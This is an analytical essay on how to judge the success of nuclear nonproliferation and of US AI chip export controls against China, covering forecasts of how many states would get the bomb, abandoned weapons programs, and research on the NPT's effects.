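# How to judge success: stopping the spread of nuclear weapons and keeping an AI lead over China

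## The two goals and what a success criterion needs

Nuclear nonproliferation is the effort to keep the number of states with nuclear weapons low. Since the late 1960s, governments have pursued it through a treaty, inspections and export limits. Most accounts describe it as a success, since nine states have nuclear weapons today and President Kennedy feared there would be 15 to 25. Since October 2022, the United States has also restricted exports of the specialized chips used for modern artificial intelligence (AI), above all to China. Defenders of that policy often cite nuclear nonproliferation as a precedent.

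In both cases governments withhold something that others need to build a technology. This can serve two goals. A government may want to prevent others from getting a capability, as when it refuses enrichment equipment to a state without a bomb. Or it may want to stay ahead of a rival that already has the capability. China already builds advanced AI models, so withholding chips cannot keep it from having the technology. At best the controls make Chinese AI weaker, scarcer or later than it would otherwise be.

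US policy has drawn on both goals, though a policy can achieve one and miss the other. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme, to keep advanced AI away from malicious actors, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. A year later the department's Bureau of Industry and Security gave a different reason for a new rule on sales to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) cites the need to maintain US "technological superiority", and its conditions are meant to stop China's computing capabilities from exceeding America's. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, cited both goals in November 2026. In the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), he praised a further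 rule for keeping chips "out of ill-intentioned hands" and for helping to protect "America's lead in the AI race".

### The nuclear regime

The legal core is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968. The text, in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, divides states into two classes. The nuclear-weapon states are those that "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, namely the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. These five promise not to pass weapons on or help others make them. All other parties promise not to acquire any, and they accept safeguards, under which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that their nuclear material stays in peaceful use. In return they keep the right to civilian nuclear technology, and all parties undertake to negotiate toward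 disarmament.

Supplier controls back up the treaty. Article III forbids exports of "especially designed or prepared" nuclear equipment to states other than the five recognized nuclear-weapon states unless the material involved is under safeguards, but it does not list the equipment. Fifteen supplier states met in Vienna between 1971 and 1974 to agree on what the phrase covered (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026). In 1974, India tested a device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied and that ran with heavy water from the United States. Seven suppliers responded by founding what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. *The Nuclear Suppliers Group* (Reitmann, 2025) describes how its rules grew. The first list covered items made for nuclear use. After inspectors found that Iraq had diverted ordinary industrial imports to a secret weapons program, the group added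 a second list in 1992 of industrial goods such as certain valves, pumps and lasers. The group now has 48 participating governments. Membership is voluntary, and each government licenses its own exports. A government considering a sale consults any other that has already refused it, so that the buyer cannot get from one supplier what another has denied.

Under these arrangements, the important fact about each state is whether it has a nuclear weapon. The suppliers don't have to stay ahead of their customers, and the treaty promises the customers help with peaceful nuclear energy.

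### AI models and the control of chips

An AI model consists largely of numbers, called parameters or weights. Developers train the model by having it process huge amounts of data and adjusting the numbers to improve its outputs. Running the model means using the trained numbers to do something, such as answer a question or write a program. Both training and running take compute, the computing power that specialized chips supply. A training run takes far more compute than a single answer, but *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) found that most AI compute already went to running models, because popular models serve so many users. A frontier model is one of the most capable models in existence at a given date.

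A capability can also spread without new chips. When a developer releases an open-weight model, anyone can download, run and modify it, and the developer cannot take it back. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which can reproduce part of the stronger model's ability without access to its weights.

Chips are easier to control than the other ingredients of AI. Data, algorithms and trained models are very easy to copy, but a chip is a physical object that a seller can withhold and an inspector can count. Few firms can make one. The Taiwanese company TSMC, which depends on machines from the Dutch company ASML, dominates production of the most advanced chips, and the American company Nvidia dominates design. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024), many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three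 manufacturers, whereas each dual-use item on the nuclear suppliers' list has between 6 and 59 worldwide.

Lauren Kahn and Michael Horowitz draw the opposite conclusion in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025). They argue that AI has no real counterpart to plutonium or enriched uranium. Smugglers have moved advanced chips to China, Chinese firms have a strong incentive to learn to make their own, and better algorithms reduce the number of chips a developer needs. In their view, export controls gain a limited amount of time. The two positions are closer than they look, because Belfield's figures measure how few firms can make a chip and are little guide to where it ends up after its first sale. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) gives the example of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out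 computing power in Southeast Asian data centers to Chinese companies. US prosecutors are investigating whether it diverted Nvidia chips to China.

The controls have changed several times. They began in October 2022 with advanced chips and the machines for making them. The Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have added some model weights, but the Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the rule. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began to consider sales to China of chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200 case by case, instead of presuming denial. In November 2026 it issued a rule on remote access, meaning the rental of computing power in a data center abroad. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the main provision, which requires exporters to get a license if they know that their chips will go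 to a data center providing more than a set amount of compute to companies headquartered in China. That amount is roughly the compute of 570 chips at the performance ceiling of the January 2026 rule. The November rule also formally removed the control on model weights.

### Four parts, and the problem of attribution

Barath Harithas of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, warns in the center's *Securing the AGI Laurel* that analysts fall into "legibility theater" when nobody defines success for such a policy. They measure what is easy to quantify, and they alternate between praising the controls and condemning them. His main example is the national total of AI chips. Totals are easy to compare, but he thinks the decisive question is whether China can gather enough chips in one place for a single laboratory to match American laboratories. A country far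 behind on the total could still do that. Concentrated compute is also an imperfect measure, since it is still an input and the controls exist because of what AI can do.

A usable success criterion needs a quantity, a baseline to compare it with, a level that counts as enough, and a date by which to judge.

Choosing what to measure is hard, even for nuclear weapons. Under the treaty's definition, the number of nuclear-weapon states can never rise above five, because states that tested after the first five don't qualify. India's test in 1974 therefore didn't change the legal number. Measuring whether nuclear weapons have spread requires a different definition, which must specify whether to count a state that builds a bomb but never explodes one.

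The baseline is what would have happened without the policy. No one can observe that, so evaluators usually use a forecast instead. For example, whether nine nuclear-armed states is a good or bad result depends on how many there would have been otherwise.

Policymakers often leave out the sufficient level. In 2022, the US national security adviser set the aim of "as large of a lead as possible" in some technologies, which includes no such level, so no result could show that the country had met it. The January 2026 rule does include a number, limiting shipments of a given chip to China to 50% of the shipments of that chip to US customers. But the limit doesn't cover China's own chips, smuggled chips or rented computing power, so the overall balance could shift a good deal even if every exporter complied.

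A success criterion needs a date because the same policy can look good early and bad later. Export controls that leave China short of chips this year also give Chinese firms a reason to build replacements, so a judgment made in 2026 may no longer hold in 2035. The NPT's parties can judge the treaty repeatedly, since they may meet every five years to review how it is working. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely.

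Even a criterion with all four parts leaves open how much of the result the policy caused. Let F be the forecast, B the outcome that would have come about without the policy, and Y the actual outcome. Then

F − Y = (F − B) + (B − Y).

The left side is the gap between what people feared and what happened, which they usually cite as the good news. The first bracket is the error in the forecast, and only the second is the effect of the policy. Suppose experts predict 12 owners of some weapon and 7 appear. If three of the other five would have dropped the idea without the policy, because of the cost or because an ally protected them, then B is 9 and the policy prevented two cases.

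It is just as hard to tell whether export controls caused an AI lead. American companies might have been ahead of Chinese ones without any controls, so the existence of a lead is weak evidence that the controls worked. Growth in the lead is only slightly better evidence. Harithas describes export controls as half of a strategy whose other half is industrial policy and partnerships that expand US computing power, so the gap could widen entirely because of what Americans built.

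### A count and a lead

The two goals also differ in their arithmetic. Write C for an actor's capability and θ for a fixed level above which that capability is dangerous. Nonproliferation keeps score with a count:

N(t) = the number of actors whose C is at least θ at time t.

A lead compares two actors, the leader A and the rival B. It can be measured as a difference (C_A − C_B), a ratio (C_A / C_B), or a lag (the time B needs to reach A's current level). None of these measures includes θ or a third actor.

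In an invented example of how far the scores can diverge, four actors each double their capability every year, and the dangerous level is 50.

| Year | A | B | C | D | Ratio of A to B | Actors at 50 or above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 20 | 10 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 80 | 40 | 20 | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 160 | 80 | 40 | 20 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 320 | 160 | 80 | 40 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 640 | 320 | 160 | 80 | 2 | 4 |

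A's lead does not shrink on any of the three measures. The ratio stays at 2, the lag stays at one year, and the difference grows from 20 to 320. Over the same period, the number of dangerous actors goes from none to all four.

If A imposes export controls that permanently set B back by one year, the ratio doubles to 4 and stays there, which looks like a lasting success. The count improves only in year 2, when B is still below 50. By year 3 the count is back at three, the same as it would be without the controls.

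The mechanism behind the table comes from *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023). In the paper's model, an actor's investment in compute determines the performance of the AI it can train, and better chips and algorithms raise the performance that each dollar buys. As a result, more actors can afford to reach a given level of performance, while the largest investors move on to something better with the same budget. The drop in cost can be very large. Training an image classifier to a standard level of accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

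The simplest version of the model assumes that budgets stay constant, that everyone benefits equally from better methods, and that actors can use only models they have trained themselves. None of these assumptions holds in practice, and the departures from them can widen or narrow the lead. Leading companies have raised their spending faster than others and keep some of their methods secret, which widens it. Some have published the weights of advanced models, which lets others use them without paying for training and immediately raises the number of actors who have them. On tasks where performance has a ceiling, such as reading handwritten digits, the leaders eventually stop improving and the rest catch up.

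The right measure of success depends on how a technology's value varies with its quality. Kahn and Horowitz call the bomb's strategic value binary, since even an old and crude weapon changes a state's position in the world. For such a technology, it makes sense to count the states that have it. They regard AI's value as continuous, which favors comparing the quality of rivals' AI, though they allow that a future superintelligence might change this.

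That seems right for AI as a whole but less so for some of its uses. A group that wants help designing a biological weapon only needs a model good enough for that task, however much better the best American model is. Pilz and colleagues see one way a lead could help, which is that whoever has the stronger model could use it to find and repair software flaws before others exploit them with weaker models. They are much less hopeful about biology, where even a very capable model may not easily find a cure for an agent that a somewhat weaker one helped to design.

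## The number of nuclear states compared with the forecasts

The comparison between nine nuclear states and a feared 15 to 25 goes back to a press conference on 21 March 1963. A reporter asked President Kennedy whether, after years of failed negotiations, he still hoped for a treaty banning nuclear tests. Kennedy (1963), in *The President's News Conference*, said he did because he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975. He then imagined a president in the 1970s facing a world where "15 or 20 or 25 nations may have these weapons".

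These totals include the four states that already had the bomb: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France. Later writers have sometimes misread them. *Predicting Proliferation* (Yusuf 2009), a history of nuclear forecasts, says Kennedy predicted 15 to 25 new nuclear states, which would make 19 to 29 in all. Kennedy's forecast was also for the 1970s and carried a condition, "unless we are successful". Comparing it with today's nine nuclear states overlooks that condition and a gap of about fifty years.

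Kennedy had used similar numbers as a candidate. In a debate with Richard Nixon on 13 October 1960, he cited signs that 10, 15 or 20 nations would have "a nuclear capacity" by the end of 1964 (Carnegie Endowment, *JFK on Nuclear Weapons and Non-Proliferation*, 2003). The phrase could mean having a bomb or being able to build one. Only five states had tested a weapon by the end of 1964, so the forecast was far too high in the first sense, but it may have been about right in the second.

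### The study behind the number

Lavoy (2004), in *Predicting Nuclear Proliferation*, traces Kennedy's 1963 warning to a secret memorandum that Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had sent him a month earlier. The memorandum can't be the only origin, because Kennedy had given nearly the same range in 1960. Its forecast was also more cautious than Kennedy's warning. McNamara expected that eight more states might acquire nuclear weapons by 1973, for a total of 12: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, West Germany and Israel. He added that many more could follow soon afterward because the cost of a weapon might fall by a factor of two to five, but he didn't say how many.

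A table attached to the memorandum estimated how many years each country would need before a first test and how strong its motive to arm was. Canada could test within one to two years, but its motivation was "very low". India needed four to five years and Japan five to six, and both had weak motives that might change if China got the bomb. Egypt wanted weapons more than most but was over ten years away. Of the 18 countries in the table that had no bomb, only China, Israel and West Germany could test within the decade and had at least a moderate motive. Adding just those three to the states that already had the bomb gives a total of seven.

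Kennedy's highest figure is hard to reach from this table. Adding all 18 countries and South Africa, which is one of McNamara's eight but is missing from the table that Lavoy reproduces, would bring the total to 23. That total includes Poland, Czechoslovakia and East Germany, which the table marks "USSR prohibits".

McNamara thought it unlikely that every country able to build a bomb would do so within the decade, because of the expense and the probable international pressure, according to the summary of the memorandum in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003). Kennedy left this distinction between ability and motive out of his public remarks, and Yusuf thinks the omission made outside experts more fearful.

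### What the intelligence agencies expected

The intelligence agencies had been working on the same question since 1957, in joint assessments called National Intelligence Estimates. The National Security Archive's *National Intelligence Estimates of the Nuclear Proliferation Problem* (2005) collects the early ones. In 1957, analysts judged that up to ten countries could produce weapons on a limited scale. They were nearly certain that a growing number would get nuclear weapons over the next decade, and gave Japan an even chance of doing so. A year later they dropped the general prediction and assessed countries individually. By 1960 they considered Sweden, West Germany and Japan unlikely to start programs unless world or domestic politics changed.

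The next estimate, printed in the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 4–3–61* (1961), covered non-communist countries. The analysts thought it unlikely that any of them would begin a weapons program in the next several years, apart from a few cases, including India, that they treated separately. They expected India to decide on a program only if China exploded a device first.

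The CIA's *Likelihood and Consequences of a Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons Systems* (1963) came three months after Kennedy's press conference. It also lists eight countries, in this case those with the physical and financial means to build usable weapons within ten years. Because the government kept the names secret for decades, Lavoy assumed that they matched McNamara's. Six do, but the CIA's list has Canada and Italy instead of Australia and South Africa.

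The analysts then asked which of the eight states would build nuclear weapons. Only China had started a weapons program. They thought Israel would probably try within several years unless outside pressure stopped it. The other six had kept to peaceful work, and the analysts thought politics would influence their choices more than wealth or skill. All of them could afford a minimal program, which cost $140–180 million up to the first explosion. The analysts therefore concluded that "there will not be widespread proliferation" over the next ten years, in a line quoted by the National Security Archive. In the same half-year, the president was warning the public of 15 or 20 nuclear states, while his intelligence agencies expected about six.

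Counts of the states able to build a bomb, which are not forecasts of how many would have one, varied just as much because analysts meant different things by "able". According to Yusuf, the National Planning Association, a private research group, found in 1960 that 12 countries could each make a few plutonium weapons within five years. The State Department's 1964 *Draft Position Paper* counts at least three or four that could decide to build a bomb and be sure of succeeding. In the mid-1960s, Time's *Nuclear Proliferation* put the number with the necessary industry and technology at about 16.

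### From four to nine

Since early 1963, six more states have built nuclear weapons, and one of the six has given them up. The dates for Israel, South Africa and Pakistan are approximate because all three built their weapons in secret.

| Date | Change | States that have ever built the bomb | States that have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 1963 | United States, Soviet Union, Britain, France | 4 | 4 |
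| 1964 | China tests | 5 | 5 |
| Late 1960s | Israel builds | 6 | 6 |
| 1974 | India tests | 7 | 7 |
| By the late 1980s | South Africa and Pakistan build | 9 | 9 |
| About 1990 | South Africa dismantles its weapons | 9 | 8 |
| 2006 | North Korea tests | 10 | 9 |

The gross increase in nuclear states is six and the net increase is five. The difference is South Africa, which, according to Lavoy, made six bombs before its government ended the program in 1989 and dismantled them. The gross figure is the better record of how often governments failed to stop a new state from building the bomb, while the net figure shows how many more nuclear states there are today. Ten states have now built the bomb, as Kennedy forecast, but the tenth tested 36 years after his date, when South Africa had already given up its weapons.

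Other definitions give other totals. Five states qualify under the nonproliferation treaty. Eight have openly tested weapons, a count that excludes Israel, which has never acknowledged having or testing any. India's place in the table depends on counting its 1974 "peaceful nuclear explosion" as a bomb, although India did not declare itself a nuclear-weapon state until 1998.

When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, part of its nuclear arsenal was in Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine. None of the three had built these weapons, and Moscow kept the means of launching them. By the end of 1996 all the warheads had gone to Russia. Anyone who counts the three as nuclear states gets 11 at the end of 1991 and eight five years later, with no new weapons programs. Including them leaves the net increase since 1963 at five, but it now consists of nine arrivals and four departures. Counting the three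 only as departures would make the record look better than it was.

### The forecast as a baseline

The next table compares the forecasts of 1963 with the number of states that had weapons at the date each forecast named.

| Forecast | What it was about | Total implied | Actual total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kennedy, for 1970 | States that might have weapons | 10 | 6 |
| Kennedy, for 1975 | States that might have weapons | 15–20 | 7 |
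| McNamara, in Lavoy, for 1973 | States that might have weapons | 12 | 6 |
| CIA, for 1973 | States thought likely to build, added to the first four | 6 | 6 |

The world had 8 to 13 fewer nuclear states in 1975 than Kennedy's numbers for that year, but no fewer in 1973 than the CIA had expected. As the analysts expected, China and Israel had built weapons by 1973 and the other six countries on their list had not, though India did a year later. This match doesn't prove that policy achieved nothing. The analysts may have assumed some American pressure in their forecast, or they may have expected too few countries to build weapons and been right only because policy stopped others.

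Kennedy's figure is a weaker baseline than the CIA's. He was arguing for a test ban, so he had reason to describe what might happen without one rather than what probably would. His figure also looks like a count of the countries able to build nuclear weapons, with little allowance for whether they wanted to. The CIA assessed ability and desire separately, and its forecast was much closer to the actual number.

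Forecasters continued to overestimate the spread of nuclear weapons after 1963. Yusuf reviews predictions over six decades and finds that most were too pessimistic, especially those of independent experts compared with those of intelligence agencies. He attributes the early exaggeration partly to the belief that technology, rather than intent, drove countries to arm. In 1966 the British writer Leonard Beaton named 24 countries that could join the nuclear states by 1995. Two of them, Pakistan and South Africa, built weapons. In 1975 the CIA, alarmed by India's test, named ten countries with both the potential and the incentive to develop nuclear explosives, and only the same two succeeded. Neither list included North Korea, which later built weapons.

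Some forecasts were too optimistic. Five days before the first Soviet test in August 1949, an American intelligence report gave mid-1953 as the most probable date. In 1962, Beaton and a colleague cited India, Sweden, Israel and Canada as countries that could build the bomb and had chosen not to, but India and Israel later built it. An estimate from January 1966 was more accurate. According to Lavoy, its analysts considered India the only country likely to start a program in the next several years, and Pakistan, Egypt and South Africa the most likely to want weapons within a decade. India, Pakistan and South Africa eventually had them.

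Defenders of the usual comparison can fairly reply that a forecast can fail because people heeded it. Kennedy's warning was explicitly conditional, and governments did act. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a limited test ban in August 1963. After China's nuclear test the following year, a presidential committee concluded that a major American effort could halt or slow the spread, according to the State Department's *Report by the Committee on Nuclear Proliferation*. President Johnson then made nonproliferation a top priority, which Lavoy credits with slowing the spread considerably.

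In 1963, CIA analysts expected pressure for a Swedish bomb to grow if the test-ban talks made no progress. They also thought that an agreement against spreading nuclear weapons would discourage even countries that refused to sign it. If they were right, policy explains part of the gap between the forecast and actual numbers of nuclear states.

But the analysts reached their low forecast before the test ban existed, and they based it on restraints already present in June 1963, including cost, opposition at home or abroad, and the lack of a strong reason to build. Canada, they wrote, had "remained out by choice". The treaty of August 1963 was also less than Kennedy had been seeking. It left underground tests legal, and a government intelligence committee judged in 1964 that the cost of testing underground was unlikely to deter anyone. If the success in Kennedy's condition meant a comprehensive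 ban, governments never achieved it, and his forecast still proved wrong. If it meant everything governments did later, including the nonproliferation treaty, the condition is very hard to test without evidence about why particular governments stopped.

A cruder baseline extends the earlier pace of spread instead of relying on expert judgment. Four states built the bomb in the just under 18 years before Kennedy spoke, or about one every four and a half years. At that pace there would have been seven builders by the end of 1975 and about 18 by the end of 2026. The actual numbers are seven and ten. By this measure, the spread had not slowed by 1975, the date in Kennedy's warning. It slowed afterward, and no new state has tested a weapon in the twenty years since 2006. Four cases are too few for a reliable trend, and decolonization has since greatly increased the number of countries that could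 try. Still, the verdict seems to depend about as much on the date of judgment as on the choice of forecast.

### What the count leaves out

A state adds one to the count whether it has a single bomb or thousands. The CIA analysts estimated that a program making one or two small weapons a year would cost $140–180 million up to the first test, and one making 15 to 30 a year would cost $600–700 million. The second program is far more dangerous, but either would add one to the count. The count also doesn't measure what the existing nuclear states do. By public estimates, the world had some 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s and has roughly 12,000 today, while the number of states with nuclear weapons has barely changed.

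It also matters which countries acquire the bomb. In July 1963 Kennedy asked Americans to imagine it in the hands of countries "stable and unstable, responsible and irresponsible", in a speech that the Carnegie Endowment reprints. Most countries on the two 1963 lists were industrial democracies friendly to the United States. Two of the six countries that went on to build the bomb, Pakistan and North Korea, were on neither list. If Canada and Sweden had the bomb instead of Pakistan and North Korea, the count would still be nine, but few people would consider the two situations equally safe. The CIA analysts also considered such differences, judging that an Israeli weapon would hardly affect the balance between the superpowers but would provoke a sharp reaction in the Middle East.

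The number of nuclear states can stay the same while many countries move closer to a bomb. The CIA analysts noted that peaceful nuclear programs were giving several states all the facilities a weapons program would need, so the number could rise rapidly if the existing restraints gave way. They estimated that Canada could test its first bomb one to two years after deciding to build one, and that Sweden and Israel would need two to three years. Only Israel went on to build one, but the 1963 count included none of the three.

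## The states that gave up nuclear programs, and what caused it

Many governments, including those of Canada and Sweden, considered or worked on nuclear weapons and then stopped. Supporters of nonproliferation cite these cases, along with the low number of nuclear states, as evidence of success. How strongly these cases support that claim depends on what counts as a program and whether outside policy helped end it.

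### How many programs there were

Bleek (2017), in *When Did (and Didn’t) States Proliferate?*, chronicles the known national efforts to get nuclear weapons since the late 1930s. He finds that 31 countries at least explored the idea of a weapons program, 17 launched one, and ten acquired deliverable weapons. About two thirds of the countries that explored the idea never got the bomb, but most of those that launched a program succeeded.

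Small differences in judgment or wording change these totals. A second summary of Bleek's paper, posted eleven days after the first, gives 16 launched programs instead of 17. A 2023 American Academy of Arts & Sciences publication refers to "more than thirty states that initiated nuclear weapons programs". That wording counts states that only explored a program as having started one, which makes most programs look like failures. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Nuclear Arms Control* says about three dozen states have shown interest in the bomb.

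Counts of the states that stopped are no more certain. The Carnegie Endowment names 22 that abandoned nuclear programs or weapons. It counts six of them, including Italy and Norway, for programs "under way or under consideration" in the 1960s. It also counts Iraq, which stopped only after losing a war in 1991, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, because they gave up Soviet warheads. *The NPT & the sources of nuclear restraint* (Potter 2010) also includes those three among four countries that eliminated nuclear arsenals. Our World in Data's *Country position on nuclear weapons* (2024) excludes them because they never had operational control of the weapons, which leaves only South Africa.

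| Definition | Number of states | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Showed interest in nuclear weapons | About 36 | Heinrich Böll Foundation |
| Explored a weapons program | 31 | Bleek |
| Launched a weapons program | 16 or 17 | Bleek |
| Acquired deliverable weapons | 10 | Bleek |
| Abandoned a program, a possible program or weapons | 22 | Carnegie Endowment |
| Gave up weapons on their territory | 4 | Potter |
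| Gave up weapons under their own control | 1 | Our World in Data |

Analysts also inflate the count of abandoned programs when they mistake other nuclear work for a weapons program, because they later record that program as abandoned. *Nuclear Hedging and Latency* (Levite 2019) argues that intelligence estimates, and many later academic studies, attributed a desire for the bomb to states that had little or none. Levite's earlier article, *Never Say Never Again*, gave the United States most of the credit for the small number of nuclear states, arguing that it had created a political climate that encouraged restraint. These arguments are in tension, because if fewer states wanted the bomb, that climate had less to prevent.

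Harald Müller and Andreas Schmidt found, according to Potter, that the share of the world's states with nuclear weapons activities declined after 1960. They attribute this partly to a 1961 United Nations resolution, proposed by Ireland, that called for an agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons. They argue that states that became independent afterward saw being non-nuclear as normal for a good member of the international community.

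However, the share of states working on nuclear weapons can fall without any of them stopping, because the total number of states can grow. Dozens of colonies became independent in the 1960s, and most could not have built a bomb. Ten states working on weapons would be 12.5% of a world of 80 states, but only about 6% of a world of 160. The later decline is harder to explain this way, because *Not That Bad* (van der Meer, 2023), citing the same research, reports that very few states have had any weapons-related activity at all since the second half of the 1980s.

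### Four states that stopped

Sweden's defense research institute began studying the bomb in 1945, and in the 1950s military leaders asked for one. In a 1957 estimate that Potter quotes, American analysts expected the first Swedish weapon in about 1961. The governing Social Democrats were divided, so they postponed the decision and let research continue. By the mid-1960s the armed forces preferred to spend the money on aircraft and other conventional arms, and many officials assumed that the United States would help them in a war with the Soviet Union. Sweden had largely decided against the bomb by the time it signed the nonproliferation treaty in 1968.

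South Korea's President Park Chung-hee began seeking nuclear weapons after Washington announced in 1970 that it would withdraw one of its two army divisions from the country. His government arranged to buy a French plant for separating plutonium from used reactor fuel. In 1975 American officials threatened to hold up financing for a South Korean power reactor and warned that the whole alliance was at risk. Seoul canceled the plant in January 1976. The United States stopped similar work in Taiwan in 1976–77 and again in 1988, after a Taiwanese nuclear scientist who had been informing the CIA defected.

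South Africa got furthest of these states, building nuclear weapons before giving them up. It enriched uranium by a process its own engineers had developed, and an American refusal to supply reactor fuel did not stop them. By 1989, when F. W. de Klerk became president, Cuban troops were leaving neighboring Angola, the Soviet threat was fading and sanctions over apartheid were hurting the country. White rule was also nearing its end, and many observers suspect that the government did not want its successor to inherit the bomb. De Klerk had the weapons dismantled, South Africa joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, and he told the public about the program in 1993.

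Libya joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1975 but pursued the bomb anyway. From the late 1990s it bought uranium-enrichment centrifuges and a weapon design from the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. In March 2003, as the United States prepared to invade Iraq, Libya approached Britain and America about talks. That October the two governments arranged the interception of a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, and in December Muammar Qaddafi renounced the program. He wanted relief from American sanctions, he had reason to fear an attack, and his engineers had made little progress with the equipment. Any of these might have been enough, so it is very difficult to say how much each contributed.

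All four are on the Carnegie Endowment's list and count equally there. American pressure clearly changed the outcome in South Korea, but it is hard to find a policy that did so in Sweden, apart from the protection Swedes expected even though they had not signed an alliance.

### Whether the treaty kept states from the bomb

Van der Meer counts five states that have acquired nuclear weapons since 1968, and only North Korea had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty before doing so. This record may overstate the treaty's effect, because governments choose whether to join, and those that don't want a bomb lose little by promising not to build one.

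An invented example shows how badly this selection problem can mislead. Suppose 80 of 100 states have no interest in the bomb, and each of the other 20 has a 10% chance of starting a program in any year, whether or not it has joined a treaty. All 80 uninterested states join, along with five of the interested ones. About 0.6% of members then start a program each year, compared with 10% of outsiders. The treaty appears to cut the risk by a factor of 17, even though it has no effect on any state's behavior.

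Christopher Way and Karthika Sasikumar studied when states joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty between 1968 and 2000. According to Potter, they found that states joined fairly quickly if they had little to fear from their neighbors or would have found a bomb hard to build, and later if joining meant giving up more. Bunk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* names six states with active weapons programs that did not join at first. India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa built the bomb, while Argentina and Brazil did not.

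Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this in a 2016 article, described in CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*. For each country in each year, they estimated how likely it was to have ratified the treaty, given its circumstances, and then matched members with non-members that looked very similar. In the matched sample, the estimated annual probability of pursuing nuclear weapons was 6.65% for non-members and 1.14% for members.

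Matching removes only the differences that researchers can observe, and a government that wants a bomb has good reason to hide that intention. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that hidden differences would have to be quite large to reverse their finding, so the treaty probably had some effect. The factor of six is less certain, because smaller hidden differences could account for part of it.

Other researchers are divided on the treaty's effect. Of 13 statistical studies that Fuhrmann and Lupu reviewed, six linked the treaty to less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke found that members were only slightly less likely to pursue weapons. They thought that the civilian technology the treaty helps to spread cancels out its benefit.

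Researchers also disagree about the stage at which the treaty works. In a statistical study that Potter describes, Bleek found that members were no less likely to start a program, but less likely to finish one. Mattiacci and Jones found instead that the nonproliferation regime discourages states from starting, but makes those that do start less likely to give up. That persistence may be another selection effect, because a government that starts despite the regime is probably determined. There are so few programs to study, and so much secrecy about when each began and ended, that changing a few dates can alter the answer.

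Some scholars think that the treaty mostly records decisions that governments had already made. Jacques Hymans attributes its apparent success to the fact "that few state leaders have desired the things it prohibits". He argues that a mixture of fear and national pride drives the unusual leaders who do seek the bomb. Etel Solingen puts more weight on economics, arguing that governments whose supporters depend on trade and foreign investment have more to lose from a weapons program than inward-looking governments do. She finds that most of the nine states she studied had chosen to stay non-nuclear before they ratified, and she counts Taiwan among those that had. But Taiwan ratified in 1970 and was still working toward a bomb in the 1980s. Potter objects that Hymans and Solingen rely on only 13 states between them.

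The best reply to these skeptics comes from CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, which argues that even a treaty without an enforcement mechanism gives other governments information they can act on. IAEA inspectors helped expose secret work in North Korea and Iran, and they verified that Libya had kept its promise to disarm. But they failed badly in Iraq, which hid a large weapons program from them until 1991. Until then, they had mainly checked the material that governments declared. Afterward the agency also began to look for undeclared material and sites, and 133 countries have since accepted a protocol that gives it wider access.

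Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that the United States and the Soviet Union enforced the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In their formal model, an ally that gets its own bomb needs its protector less and becomes harder to influence, as the Americans had found with France and the Soviets with China. Each superpower might still have armed its allies to strengthen its side, but if both held their allies back, each kept its influence and neither fell behind, which made enforcement worthwhile. CSIS objects that the treaty outlived the Cold War, and that France, China, Argentina and Brazil all joined after the Berlin Wall fell. If Coe and Vaynman are right about the earlier decades, the treaty's effect in those years is almost impossible to separate from that of superpower pressure.

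### Sanctions and supply controls

Sanctions have a selection problem too, but it makes them look less effective than they are. In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), Nicholas Miller observes that sanctions have rarely ended a nuclear program since the late 1970s, when Congress passed laws that made American threats credible. He argues that the threat of sanctions kept states that relied on the United States for trade or protection from starting programs. The states that went ahead, and were therefore sanctioned, were mostly isolated ones with little to lose.

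Miller tested this on a worldwide sample of countries from 1950 to 2000, and found that dependence on the United States made a state less likely to start a program once the threat was credible. His case studies of South Korea and Taiwan support the mechanism. The timing weakens this evidence, because in the 1970s many states were also joining the treaty and suppliers were tightening their rules, and both changes would also have reduced the number of new programs.

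Access to civilian nuclear technology can give outsiders leverage over a state. Miller (2017), in *Nuclear Energy and the Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, finds that countries with nuclear energy programs have not been significantly more likely to pursue or acquire the bomb. Such programs increase a state's technical ability, but they also make the state easier to spy on and more vulnerable to outside pressure. For example, the United States had leverage over South Korea because it could withhold financing for a reactor that South Korea wanted.

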